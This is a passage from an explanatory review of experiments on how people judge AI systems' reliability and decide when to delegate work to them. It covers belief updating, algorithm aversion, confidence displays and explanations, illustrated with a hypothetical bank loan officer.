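These studies measured beliefs, but a wrong belief about a system matters only if people act on it. *Offloading under cognitive load* (Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Weis and Wiese that separately varied how reliable a tool was and how reliable people believed it to be. People judged rotated figures, and could rotate them in their heads or turn a knob that rotated them on the screen. They used the knob less when it was less reliable, and also when they wrongly believed it was.

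Other experiments from the same group suggest that people infer ability from what a system appears to be for. Participants gave more work to an app when its description mentioned expertise in the task. They also tended to give arithmetic to a robot without social skills and social tasks to a robot with them, although both robots were equally good at arithmetic.

Wahn and colleagues used a task in which 19 circles move around a screen for 11 seconds. Six of them are targets, which look like the others once the circles start moving. Participants choose how many targets to follow and point them out afterwards, gaining a point for each right choice and losing one for each mistake. When working alone, people chose to follow between three and four. They then worked with a "computer partner" that followed whichever targets they left to it and never made a mistake.

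One group of 26 students received no information about the computer's ability and kept 2.7 targets on average. Another 26 read beforehand that it was flawless however many targets it had, and they still kept 2.2. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.117). Most of the second group believed what they had read, so doubt about the computer can't be the main reason they kept any targets. The researchers suspected that people kept targets because they didn't want to sit and wait, or felt they ought to do the job they were paid for.

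In *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm* (Wahn and Schmitz, 2024), students who left all six targets to the computer could solve a puzzle on paper for an extra ten cents. But if their joint accuracy with the computer on the circles fell below 90%, they would lose the extra money and five of their 15 euros. Students who did not know the computer's accuracy handed over the whole task in 51% of rounds, and those who knew the computer was flawless did so in 82%.

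The two studies can be compared by the share of targets that people followed when working alone but later left to the computer. The figures in the first row are estimates based on the groups' averages.

| | Computer's ability unknown | Told it was flawless |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else to do (2023) | 22% | 35% |
| Puzzles to solve (2024) | 55% | 85% |

When Wahn and Schmitz analysed all four groups together, both the puzzles and the information increased offloading. The puzzles accounted for 28% of the variation between people and the information for 8%. It isn't clear that information matters more when people have something else to do, because the difference in its effect was not significant. With 26 people per group, the 2023 study was probably too small to detect the effect of information by itself.

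These students received true information about a perfect computer, which corrected their underestimate of it. The experiment with the knob is better evidence that false beliefs also change behaviour. Together, the two studies support the assumption behind the loan officer's rule that people hand over more work to a system they think is better. But as in the studies of reminders, belief is only one influence. Telling loan officers how accurate the system is may change their behaviour less than giving them other work to do.

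### When overestimating the system leads to a loss

Overestimating a system does harm if it leads someone to hand over a case she would have handled better herself. The multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues make it possible to check each step, because participants also answered the questions after seeing the model's answer and explanation.

People overestimated both models and chose the model's answer 82% of the time, but they did almost as well as the models alone. They got 51% of the questions right with GPT-3.5, which got 52%, and 45% with PaLM2, which got 47%. When people overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. In an earlier study, lay people working alone on similar questions got about 35% right. A more realistic opinion of the models would have helped these participants little, because their own answers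 were no better.

Overestimating a system is more dangerous for people who are good at the task. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a study in which physicians interpreted electrocardiograms with advice from a computer. Correct advice made them more accurate, but wrong advice made them far less accurate than they were with no advice. They must have known enough to get many of those cases right on their own.

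Whether such advice does harm overall depends on how often it is wrong. If it raises physicians' accuracy by 10 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 30 when it is wrong, their overall accuracy improves as long as the advice is wrong less than a quarter of the time. The physicians' results don't show that they had overestimated the system beforehand, because they might have rated it correctly and still been unable to spot its mistakes.

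The event-planning results come closer to showing the whole sequence, since people with more confidence in GPT-4 were more likely to ask for its flawed plan. But participants chose whether to ask for it, so other differences between those who did and those who didn't could explain part of what the plan's users missed. Their plans also contained extra detail, which has to be weighed against the loss of one key step.

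Long before language models, a 1989 probability analysis by Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, showed that people with advice can easily do worse than people without it, even if the system alone does much better than the people. How useful the advice is depends heavily on whether people can tell when the system, or they themselves, are likely to be wrong.

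To see how much skill this takes, suppose the loan officer has to predict whether each of 100 applicants will repay. She gets 70 right, the system gets 80 right, and their mistakes are independent.

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 56 | 14 |
| Officer wrong | 24 | 6 |

She and the system disagree about 38 applicants, and since there are only two possible predictions, one of them is right each time. If she always follows the system, she gets 80 right. If she considers its advice but settles the disagreements no better than a coin toss would, she gets 75 right on average, the 56 that both predict correctly plus 19 of the 38. To beat 80, she has to side with the right prediction in more than 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63%.

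She does worse than she would alone if she sides with the right prediction in fewer than 14 cases. Bad luck alone would not explain this, but it could happen if the system's wrong predictions came with especially convincing reasons. The participants who read explanations from language models could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, so an officer who relied on such explanations would have little chance of doing better than the system and might do better to follow it. That conclusion holds only if the system is more accurate than she is, and people who overestimate a system tend to misjudge this.

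### Expecting too little of the system

People also underestimate systems, sometimes after watching them work. After 50 rounds in which the computer had followed up to six targets without a mistake, Wahn and Schmitz asked the students how many it could follow accurately. Of the 26 who had received no information, ten gave a number below six.

This cost the students money. A typical student, who solved nearly nine out of ten puzzles, would earn about €4.45 by handing over every round if the computer met the standard, and lose €5 if it didn't. She should have handed over everything once she thought the computer more than about 53% likely to meet it. Students without information kept at least some of the targets in half the rounds. Boredom and the wish to do the job they were paid for could no longer explain much of this, because students told that the computer was flawless faced the same puzzles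 and pay and kept targets in only 18% of rounds.

Experts may be especially reluctant to take a system's advice. Logg and colleagues compared forecasts by 70 people who worked in US national security with forecasts by 301 lay people. Participants estimated the chances of three events, including the United Kingdom formally beginning to leave the European Union before July 2017, and then received advice. Lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The professionals were about as accurate as lay people when the advice came from people, and less accurate when it came from an algorithm.

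Three events are too few to show how much accuracy experts generally lose this way, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. The professionals also discounted human advice, so they may have overrated themselves more than they underrated the algorithm. This fits the airline experiment, in which confidence in their own estimates made people reluctant to use the algorithm more than doubts about it did.

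An estimate can also become too low when a system improves and people still expect only what earlier versions could do. The language models in these experiments date from 2022 to 2024, so the size of the errors is weak evidence of how people judge newer ones. People's tendency to be impressed by long explanations, or to infer one ability from another, may persist with newer models.

Suppose the bank's officers believe that the system grades 75% of applicants correctly. The old version graded only 60% correctly, and an update raises this to 90%, but the officers' belief stays the same. An officer who grades 70% correctly herself would have handed her cases to the old version and lost ten correct grades in every hundred. With the new version, she underestimates the system but is right to hand over her cases. Her colleague, who grades 80% correctly, was right to keep his cases before the update.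 If he still keeps them, he will now lose ten correct grades in every hundred.

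## Revising the estimate after seeing the system work

The colleague who keeps his cases because he thinks the system is only 75% accurate could correct his mistake by watching the new version work. He would have to find out which of its answers are right and revise his estimate by the right amount. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measures how much people revise their estimates after each answer.

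### How far one answer should move a belief

The standard for comparison is Bayes' rule, a theorem about revising a probability when new evidence arrives. One way to apply it is to treat a starting belief as if it rested on a few answers already seen. Suppose the loan officer gives a new system a 60% chance of grading the next applicant correctly, and holds this belief about as firmly as if she had seen four answers, 2.4 of them right. If the next answer is right, she has 3.4 right out of five, and her belief should rise to 68%. If it is wrong, she has 2.4 out of five, and her belief should fall to 48%. The general formula is

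*change in belief = (result − current belief) ÷ (answers behind the belief + 1)*,

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A user's estimate of a system's accuracy should change less when it is firmly held. If she expects the system to be right 60% of the time, based on 19 answers, a right answer should raise her estimate by two percentage points and a wrong one should lower it by three. Surprising results should also change the estimate more than expected ones. If she expects the system to be right 90% of the time, based on four answers, a right answer should raise her estimate by two points, but a wrong one should lower it by 18.

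Researchers can measure how firmly someone holds a belief by asking what she would think if the system's next answer were right, and what she would think if it were wrong. The officer would say 68% and 48%. The gap is 20 points, or one-fifth, so the next answer makes up one-fifth of her new estimate, and her existing belief has the weight of four answers. Biswas and colleagues used this method to work out how much each participant should revise their estimate.

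### Three tasks with one assistant

In three tasks with the same AI assistant, 240 American adults judged whether sentences were grammatical, planned day trips and answered questions about pictures. Each task had ten questions. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the trips and 90% of the pictures. The order of the tasks varied from person to person.

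For each question, participants chose whether to answer it themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the assistant's answer, the correct answer and their own answer if they had given one. Finally, they estimated the assistant's chance of getting the next question right and rated their confidence in themselves.

People changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required (a ratio of 0.52, where 1 would be the full change). Psychologists have known about this tendency since the 1960s and call it conservatism. The table shows how it would affect the estimate of the officer who starts at 60%, with an initial belief that carries as much weight as four answers.

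| Right answers out of ten | Belief under Bayes' rule | Belief if she moves 0.52 times as far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 49% |
| 6 | 60% | 60% |
| 9 | 81% | 71% |

Her slowness to revise her estimate does harm only if it changes her choice. If she grades 75% of such applicants correctly and the system has got nine out of ten right, she should leave them to the system, but she will grade them herself because she thinks the system gets 71% right.

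Slow updating can also protect a user from bad luck. If a system that is right 90% of the time gets its first two answers wrong, updating by Bayes' rule lowers her estimate of its accuracy from 60% to 40%. Moving half as far leaves her estimate at about 50%, which is closer to the true 90%.

The figure of one-half is approximate. It comes from 3,430 of the 7,200 trials, because Biswas and colleagues left out people whose answers about imagined results made no sense, such as those who expected to trust the assistant less after a right answer. Looser rules gave ratios of 0.47 to 0.49. All these estimates depend on people's guesses about how they would react, so someone who overestimates how much one answer would sway her will later seem to update too little. Random errors in these guesses also push the ratio towards zero. People probably update too slowly, but the ratio may overstate by how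 much.

### Carrying a belief from one task to the next

A person whose belief in the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues count this as irrational, because in their benchmark people start afresh with each task.

Starting afresh is rational only if a system's ability on one task says nothing about its ability on another, which is doubtful when the same system does both. Suppose half of all grading systems are good and grade 80% of every type of applicant correctly, while the other half are poor and grade 50% correctly. Before seeing any results, the officer should expect her bank's system to grade 65% correctly. If it then gets eight out of ten salaried applicants right, the odds are about seven to one that it is a good one. She should now expect it to grade 76% of self-employed applicants correctly,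 rather than going back to 65%, even though she has not seen it grade any of them.

Real systems are more uneven than this, and how much of a belief people should carry over depends on how closely a system's abilities are correlated. The experiment can't show how closely they are correlated in real systems, because the researchers chose the accuracies themselves.

The effect may also be smaller than 3 to 4 points. Some people expect a lot from AI on every task, so their beliefs will be high at the end of one task and at the start of the next even if they carry nothing over. When Biswas and colleagues compared each person's beliefs only with that person's own beliefs on other tasks, the effect fell to 0.4 points, which could be due to chance. This comparison probably understates the effect, because it uses only two starting beliefs per person, and someone who happens to start the second task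 with a high belief will also tend to finish it with a high belief, which hides some of the carry-over into the third.

The random order of the tasks allows a better test, which shows a real but modest carry-over from one task to the next. People who had just seen the assistant get 90% of the picture questions right started the next task about 5 points higher than people who had just seen it get 30% of the grammar questions right.

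People made a more serious mistake in hardly distinguishing between the tasks. The assistant was three times as accurate on pictures as on grammar. Yet among people who had finished the previous task with the same belief, expectations at the start of a new one differed by less than 3 points between grammar, trips and pictures. They seem to have had one general opinion of the assistant, like the officer who knows a system's average but not that it does badly with new clients.

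People can also apply their opinion of one system to another. Biswas and colleagues cite experiments by Richardson and others in which people who had used a poor algorithm became less willing to use other, unrelated ones. This is harder to defend than carrying an opinion over within one system, since the failure of one supplier's product is weak evidence about another's.

General attitudes affected people's beliefs before they had any evidence. Each additional point on a five-point scale of trust in automation was associated with a starting belief 7 to 8 points higher. People who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire also expected more of the assistant, by about 2 points for each point on the questionnaire's scale. Their higher expectations would have put them closer to the truth on the pictures and further from it on the grammar.

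### Belief in the system and belief in oneself

According to the paper's abstract, belief in the assistant is the main driver of delegation, though self-confidence has some effect of its own. In the introduction, the claim is stronger: self-confidence did not predict delegation once belief was taken into account. But when the paper analyses both together, belief has a coefficient of 1.92 and self-confidence one of −1.54. For someone equally likely to delegate or not, 10 more points of belief raise the chance of delegating to about 55%, and 10 more points of self-confidence lower it to about 46%. Each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.3, so the two influences may well be equally strong.

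This nearly matches Lee and Moray's hypothesis, which predicts that the two coefficients are equal and opposite. The match was even closer for the event planners. When predicting who would ask for GPT-4's plan, Colombatto and colleagues found coefficients of 1.64 for confidence in GPT-4 and −1.68 for self-confidence.

Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, found instead that people accepted or rejected an AI system's suggestions according to their confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the system. The accompanying data set, *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022), comes from 100 people who solved 30 chess puzzles with AI assistance, choosing their own move first and receiving feedback on each puzzle. Having their own move to defend may have made self-confidence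 matter more than it did for people who delegated before working on the question. But self-confidence doesn't always determine how people use visible advice, because it made no difference to the students who sorted products with an aid's cue on the screen.

Chong and colleagues also found that people often blamed themselves when the AI system was at fault, and so kept relying on a system that performed poorly. When someone accepts a bad move and fails to solve the puzzle, she can't tell from the result whether she should think less of the system or of herself. If she decides that she is a weak player, she will be more willing to accept the next bad suggestion. A loan officer could make the same mistake after approving a loan on the system's advice and seeing it default. Biswas and colleagues reduced this risk by showing people separately whether the assistant's answer and their own were right.

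### Why a few errors can turn people away

Slow updating seems to conflict with the best-known finding about algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

In the first experiment, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer. Their task was to forecast each student's later success, as a percentile of the class, from real applications to a business school. A statistical model using the same information was more accurate than they were. One group made 15 forecasts and saw how each compared with the true result. A second saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then made a single choice of whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.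 They could earn a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

Across the five experiments, people who had seen the model perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human when both make the same mistake.

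This reluctance may hurt businesses. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that used them made fewer forecasting errors, although they may have been better run in other ways.

The two findings may be compatible because Dietvorst and colleagues recorded a choice, whereas Biswas and colleagues measured a belief, and a small change in belief can reverse a choice. Suppose the officer thinks the system gets 72% right and she gets 70% right, and she gives her estimate for the system as much weight as four observed answers. After one wrong answer, she should lower that estimate by about 14 points. If she lowers it by only half as much, to about 65%, she has underreacted, but she now rates the system below herself. If she has to choose one method for every case, she will stop using the system.

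People's expectations may also differ, and Bayes' rule itself requires a large change when someone expects hardly any mistakes and then sees one. Forecasts of a percentile almost always miss by some amount, so people who watched 15 of them saw many misses, though some were small, whereas the answers in the experiment with three tasks were either right or wrong. Biswas and colleagues also estimated one ratio for right and wrong answers together, which could hide a strong reaction to errors and almost none to successes.

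These explanations don't account for people who saw both forecasters and still preferred the worse one. They may have judged the model more harshly, as Dietvorst and colleagues believe, or they may have wanted something other than the smallest average error. *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022) cites a later experiment by Dietvorst and Bharti in which people gave more weight to the chance of a perfect forecast than to overall accuracy. Someone who hopes for a few perfect forecasts may prefer her own judgement even if she is further off on average. She may also expect to improve with practice and assume the model won't.

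### Comparing one's own accuracy with the system's

In their own experiments, Liang and colleagues told students that an algorithm was right 70% of the time and let them find out their own accuracy, so they could compare the two. The main task was to decide whether dots on a screen were drifting left or right. Half the displays were easy and half were so hard that most people did little better than chance, while the algorithm was right on 70% of each kind. In one experiment, 162 students could get the algorithm's answer by pressing a key and waiting one second.

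| | Easier displays | Harder displays | All displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone, in training | 94% | 53% | 73.5% |
| Algorithm alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Students who could ask the algorithm | 95% | 61% | 78% |
| Best split between the two | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

The students asked the algorithm for help more often on harder displays. The typical student asked on seven of 240 easier displays, while the average rate on the harder ones was 30% to 40%, depending on the training. The students obtained about half of the possible gain. They usually followed the algorithm's answer when they asked for help on a harder display, so they lost points mainly by not asking often enough.

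These people divided the work much better than the users of the image classifier, but their task was easier to divide. They could see at a glance whether a display was hard, and the difference between 94% and 53% is easy to notice. The officer who correctly grades 90% of salaried applicants and 45% of the self-employed is in a similar position if she knows these figures, but most types of case don't differ so clearly.

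Practice on the harder displays made students ask for help with them more often (40% of the time, compared with 30% without it). Summaries of their results after each block of 80 displays had no overall effect. But students who had practised only on easier displays asked for help on 15% of all displays if they received summaries, compared with 24% if they did not. Liang and colleagues suspect that these students used the summaries to follow their own progress rather than to compare themselves with the algorithm.

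In the next experiment, with 65 students, the summaries also showed the algorithm's results. Half the students also read that asking for help on every harder display was the best strategy. Those students asked for help on 56% of the harder displays and the others on 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some students said they wanted to compete with the algorithm, and others may have wanted to practise or avoid the one-second wait. Another reminder that the algorithm is more accurate would probably change little for such people.

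Telling people that a system is better can still change their preferences. Liang and colleagues cite a study by Bigman and Gray in which people preferred a human doctor to an equally accurate algorithm, but changed their minds when told that the algorithm would do better.

The stated accuracy may also have made students more tolerant of mistakes. Liang and colleagues looked at 73 students who asked for help on an easier display early in the experiment, when they could see whether the algorithm was wrong. Even those who had seen only mistakes went on to ask for help with harder displays. The researchers suggest that these students expected mistakes because they knew the algorithm was right only 70% of the time. This agrees with Bayes' rule, since one mistake should hardly change a firm belief that a system is 70% accurate. But every student knew the algorithm's accuracy, so the experiment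 doesn't show whether they would have stopped asking for help if they hadn't known it.

### Which feedback helps

Feedback can make people use a good rule less. In a 1986 experiment described by Liang and colleagues, Arkes and others asked people to guess from three grades whether a student had won honours. A simple rule was right 70% of the time: say yes if at least two grades were As. The researchers warned some participants that most people who tried to beat the rule did much worse. Most still departed from it and scored lower than the rule would have, and they departed from it more when they received feedback. They may have taken each failure of the rule as a sign that they could have spotted the exception.

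A count of correct answers for each type of case, with the person's accuracy beside the system's, therefore seems more useful than results for single cases. People shown a hundred separate results have to do the counting, and in the image experiments such feedback hardly changed what people delegated, though many participants were probably not paying attention. Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users a running count, such as eight right out of ten, but they did not test it. The experiments with dots suggest that a count is most useful to people who have tried the hard cases themselves and also see the system's figure.

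A short count can mislead. A system that is right 80% of the time will get six or fewer right in about one of every eight sets of ten cases. If the bank's officers pool 400 results, the share the system got right will usually be within four percentage points of its true accuracy. Pooling works less well for estimating an officer's own accuracy, because it gives the average for all officers.

### When the truth comes late or never

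People who never learn whether the system was right may still come to trust it more. In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues had 300 people plan four events and gave about half of them, chosen at random, GPT-4's plans for the second and third. The researchers had removed three key steps from each of GPT-4's plans. Nobody told the participants how good their own plans were.

Those who received the plans became more confident in GPT-4 and, on average, in themselves. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so it must have caused the increase in confidence. The extra confidence had some basis, because their plans covered 56% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 44% for people who planned alone. But they included only 18% of the steps that GPT-4 had left out, compared with 25% for the other group. They could see the detail that GPT-4 had added but not the steps it had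 missed. The increase did not clearly last, as the two groups' confidence in GPT-4 did not differ significantly before the fourth event, which everyone planned alone.

At work, people may see the system's answers only on the cases they hand over. Someone who overrates the system hands over many cases and so has a chance to notice that it does badly, but someone who underrates it hands over none and gets no evidence against her belief. Experimenters can avoid this problem by showing the system's answer on every case, as Biswas and colleagues did. A bank could do the same by having the system also grade the applicants that loan officers assess themselves, then showing the officers its grades once the outcomes are known.

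Loan results take years, but the bank can test both the system and the officer on old files. It should choose loans that the supplier did not use to build the system, because a system may do better on cases it has learned from. Old loans also cover only applicants the bank accepted, so they provide little evidence of how well the system judges applicants the bank would have refused.

A late result may also concern a version that the bank no longer uses. Suppose the colleague, who grades 80% of applicants correctly, has seen the old version get 60 out of 100 right. The bank replaces it with one that gets 90% right and shows him each of its results, even on cases he keeps. If he continues his count as if the system were the same, he will need 200 more results before his estimate reaches 80% (240 right out of 300). If he counts the old record as only ten answers, six of them right, he will need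 20 (24 right out of 30). Until then, he will keep cases that he should hand over, which will lead to about 20 more wrong grades with the first method and two more with the second.

How much of the old record the officer should keep depends on how much the system has changed, just as how much he infers from one task about another should depend on how closely the system's abilities at the two are related. Starting again after a minor update would discard useful evidence, but after a major one the old record may be almost useless, and the new version may be better with salaried applicants but worse with the self-employed. He can't judge this if nobody tells him about the update, so the bank should announce each new version and run it on the same old applications as the last one. Its officers can then see which of their beliefs about the system still hold.

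## Showing how reliable the system is on each case

Running each new version on old applications shows the officers how often the system grades a type of applicant correctly. But a system that grades 75% of self-employed applicants correctly may be almost certain to be right about one of them and little better than guessing about another. To help an officer judge whether the grade for a particular applicant is right, a display can show the system's confidence in that grade, the reasons for it, or the system's record with similar applicants.

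### A less accurate system can help more

Suppose the officer grades 70% of applicants correctly and can choose between two systems. The first is right 80% of the time and attaches a confidence of 80% to every grade. The second is right only 75% of the time, but its confidence varies. It attaches 95% to 60 of every 100 grades and gets 57 of those right, and it attaches 45% to the other 40 and gets 18 right. If she hands over every file on which the system's confidence is above 70%, then

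*joint accuracy = share handed over × system's accuracy on those files + share kept × own accuracy on those files*.

With the first system, she hands over all 100 files and 80% are graded correctly. With the second, she hands over 60 files and grades the 40 on which the system's confidence is low. The system is right on 95% of its files and she is right on 70% of hers, which gives 0.60 × 95 + 0.40 × 70 = 85%. If the second system graded every file, it would make 25 mistakes, compared with 20 for the first, but 22 of the 25 would be on the files she grades herself.

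She gains only if she does well on those 40 files. If she got half of them right, the total would be 77% and the first system would be better. This could easily happen, because files that are hard for the system are often hard for people too, as the photographs were in the image experiments.

Li and Steyvers derived the same result from a general model and tested it on 110 people. Participants watched coloured dots fall down a screen for three seconds, named the most common of four colours and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer before learning the correct one. Each participant did this 100 times with one of five assistants, whose accuracy and confidence the researchers controlled. An AUC of 0.50 means the assistant's confidence was uninformative.

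| Assistant's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People whose assistant gave uninformative confidence did about as well as the assistant alone. The last assistant was slightly less accurate than the people it advised, yet they did significantly better than people with any of the first three. If its confidence had shown perfectly when it was right, they could have followed it on the 55% of rounds it got right and relied on themselves for the rest. If they got 57% of those remaining rounds right, their overall accuracy would have been about 81%, close to the 78% they achieved.

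An AUC of 0.99 is far above what language models usually reach. The internal probabilities of the older models that Steyvers and colleagues studied had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. With confidence at about that level, the participants did only two points better than with uninformative confidence. A difference that small could be due to chance, with 21 to 23 people per group. But the formula in Li and Steyvers' model also gives a modest gain, about five points for someone who is right 55% of the time on every case and uses the confidence perfectly.

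The participants also had 100 chances to learn how well the assistant's confidence matched its accuracy, whereas a loan officer may wait years for one result. And a confidence display doesn't correct her opinion of her own grading, so if she overrates it, she may still keep files she should hand over to the system.

### Explaining how the system works

Explanations of a system can change what people think of their own ability. *Knowing (Not) to Know* tested this with 149 German real estate agents, who each predicted the listing prices of four apartments. A prediction counted as accurate if it was within 10% of the actual price. The agents could delegate any of the predictions to an AI model.

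Before they began, half of the agents saw graphs of how the model's predicted price changed on average with each of eight features, such as living space and year of construction. They also saw the model's reasons for three example apartments, but not for the apartments they had to assign. Nobody learned how accurate the model was.

| | No explanations | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy that agents expected of themselves | 54% | 44% |
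| Agents' actual accuracy | 11% | 14% |
| Apartments delegated | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, agents and model together | €335,000 | €184,000 |

The explanations lowered the agents' confidence without clearly improving their predictions. The agents remained very overconfident and would have done better to delegate every apartment to the model, whose average error was €114,000. Assigning each apartment to the agent or the model, whichever predicted it better, would have reduced the average error to €92,000.

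In the paper's account, officers compare the system's reasoning with their own. An officer might learn from such graphs that the system gives great weight to whether an applicant is a new client, a factor she has always ignored. She may then doubt her own judgement of new clients and hand those cases to the system. The agents' estimates of the model's accuracy did not change significantly, which fits this account. But their trust in the model, measured by a questionnaire, did rise, and the paper attributes about 31% of the extra delegation to it, so lower confidence in themselves can't have been the whole reason.

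It is less clear that the agents became good at choosing which apartments to delegate. Each agent also decided whether to delegate one apartment before seeing any of its details, and the explanations did not reduce the error on the apartments kept in these blind choices. *Knowing (Not) to Know* concludes that the explanations had not taught the agents to price apartments, so the improvement on the other apartments must have come from better choices about which to delegate.

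In the same regression, agents without explanations made larger errors on the apartments they kept after reading the details than on those they kept blind, by about €139,000 (p < 0.1). With explanations, their errors were about €35,000 smaller after reading the details. The explanations may therefore have mostly stopped agents from keeping the wrong apartments, with results only slightly better than choosing blind. These estimates are rough because a few expensive apartments can dominate an average error in euros. Many of the additional apartments that agents delegated were in Munich and Berlin.

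The second experiment was closer to the loan officer's work. After the researchers excluded inattentive participants, the sample was 152 people from finance and insurance, who predicted whether borrowers had repaid 30 loans. Those who saw explanations of the model's logic overestimated their own accuracy by 4 percentage points, compared with 12 for the others. They also delegated more of the loans to the model (59% compared with 54%), and their joint accuracy with it was higher (66% compared with 63%). The model alone appears to have been right on just under 70% of the loans, so these participants, too, would probably have been more accurate if they had delegated every loan.

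This time the participants rated their confidence on every loan. The researchers had tested the loans on other people beforehand and counted a loan as easier if at least 70% of those people had predicted it correctly.

| | Accuracy in the earlier test | Confidence without explanations | Confidence with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |
| Harder loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |

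People were 34 points more accurate on the easier loans, but only 2 points more confident about them without explanations and 5 points more confident with explanations. The explanations made their confidence more sensitive to this difference, but they still felt nearly as sure about loans they were likely to get wrong as about loans they were likely to get right. They were already underconfident on the easier loans, and the explanations made them more underconfident. The paper warns that some experts may come to delegate work they do well.

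Confidence fell mainly among people who said the model's logic differed from their own, and hardly changed among those who found it similar. The researchers sorted people by what they said after seeing the explanations, so other differences between the two groups could be responsible. If the pattern is real, the explanations won't make an officer doubt herself when she makes the same mistake as the system.

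### Explaining a single answer

Many systems explain each recommendation separately. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI model's recommendation and could then change their answer. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the recommendation. The model had been 98% accurate in tests, so the researchers altered some of the data it received until its recommendations were right only half the time.

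On average, out of twelve cars, people gave up a right answer for wrong advice on 1 and corrected a wrong answer on 0.6, so the advice made them slightly less accurate. This is unsurprising, because the system was right only half the time on a question with two possible answers, which is no better than chance.

Matschak and colleagues then asked people how transparent and competent they found the model, and how far they held it responsible for the results. Explanations made the model seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent trusted it more and held it more responsible, and people with either attitude gave up right answers more often. When the researchers controlled for trust and responsibility, people who found the model more transparent gave up fewer right answers. In the statistical analysis, this benefit was smaller than the harm linked to trust and responsibility.

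The evidence that explanations themselves do harm is weaker. The correlation between seeing explanations and giving up right answers was 0.105, which corresponds to giving up the right answer on about 0.3 more cars in twelve and could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14). The randomised part of the experiment therefore doesn't establish that explanations made decisions worse. The links between attitudes and mistakes are stronger, but people answered the questionnaire after the task. Someone who had just followed the model several times may have called it competent, or held it responsible, to justify following it.

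The real estate agents also trusted their model more after seeing explanations, and they did better. The two studies differ in what people saw and when, but the quality of the models may explain more of the difference in results. The agents' model was far more accurate than they were, so almost anything that made them delegate more would have helped, while any trust in the car model was too much. A bank can't tell from such studies whether explanations will help its officers unless it knows how accurate its own system is compared with them.

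Matschak and colleagues suggest several safeguards. People could record their own answer before seeing the explanation, and the display could warn them when an explanation may be imprecise. It could also remind them that the decision remains theirs, or ask them to justify changing their answer. The experiment did not test any of these.

### The system's record and facts about the task

A display can also show how well the system does on cases that share some feature with the current one. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this kind of display with 240 Americans. Participants saw a person's age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, and had to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They first decided for each of twelve people whether to delegate the judgement to an AI model, and then judged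 all twelve themselves.

One group could open charts of how income varied with each feature, such as the share of people in each occupation who earned more than $50,000. Another could open charts of the model's accuracy for each feature. A third group had both sets of charts and a fourth had neither. The table compares the first three groups with the fourth.

| Charts | Change in joint accuracy | Change in cases delegated, out of 12 |
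|---|---|---|
| Incomes | +1.7 points | −0.9 |
| Model's accuracy | +2.5 points | +1.0 |
| Both | +7.2 points | +0.7 |

Only the group that saw both sets of charts did significantly better than the group that saw none, by a little less than one right answer in twelve. The model was more accurate than the participants, so simply delegating more would have raised their scores. But people who saw both sets delegated no more than people who saw only the model's accuracy, and they scored nearly five points higher. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the people who saw both sets chose better cases to delegate.

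The researchers aren't sure why one set of charts was not enough. They suggest that the income charts help people judge themselves, the accuracy charts help them judge the model, and delegation requires both judgements. The income charts may also have helped people answer the cases they kept. People who saw only these charts felt more capable and delegated less, which could have offset any improvement in their own answers.

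Just before choosing whether to delegate each case, participants rated how well suited they and the model were to it, and both ratings predicted the choice. For someone otherwise equally likely to delegate or not, rating the model 10 points higher went with a 69% chance of delegating, and rating themselves 10 points higher went with a 27% chance. This counts against the proposal in *Knowing (Not) to Know* that people consider only their own ability. However, having to give both ratings may have prompted people to make a comparison they would not otherwise have made.

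The accuracy charts also made the task more mentally demanding, while the income charts alone did not. Participants had only four features to consider, far fewer than a loan file contains, because the researchers left out six others to avoid overloading them.

Records by single features can also mislead. Suppose the system grades 75% of the self-employed and 90% of applicants under 30 correctly. Its accuracy for self-employed applicants under 30 could still be lower than both figures. The bank could measure that group separately, but narrower groups contain fewer old files, so the result would be less reliable. The system's confidence in a single grade can reflect every feature at once, so if that confidence is accurate, it is more useful than any such record.

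### Whether language models state their confidence accurately

A display can show reliability accurately only if the system is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. The image classifier's scores met this condition well enough to divide the work. Most people who use a language model see only the confidence it states in words or as a percentage, and recent evidence on how reliable these statements are is mixed.

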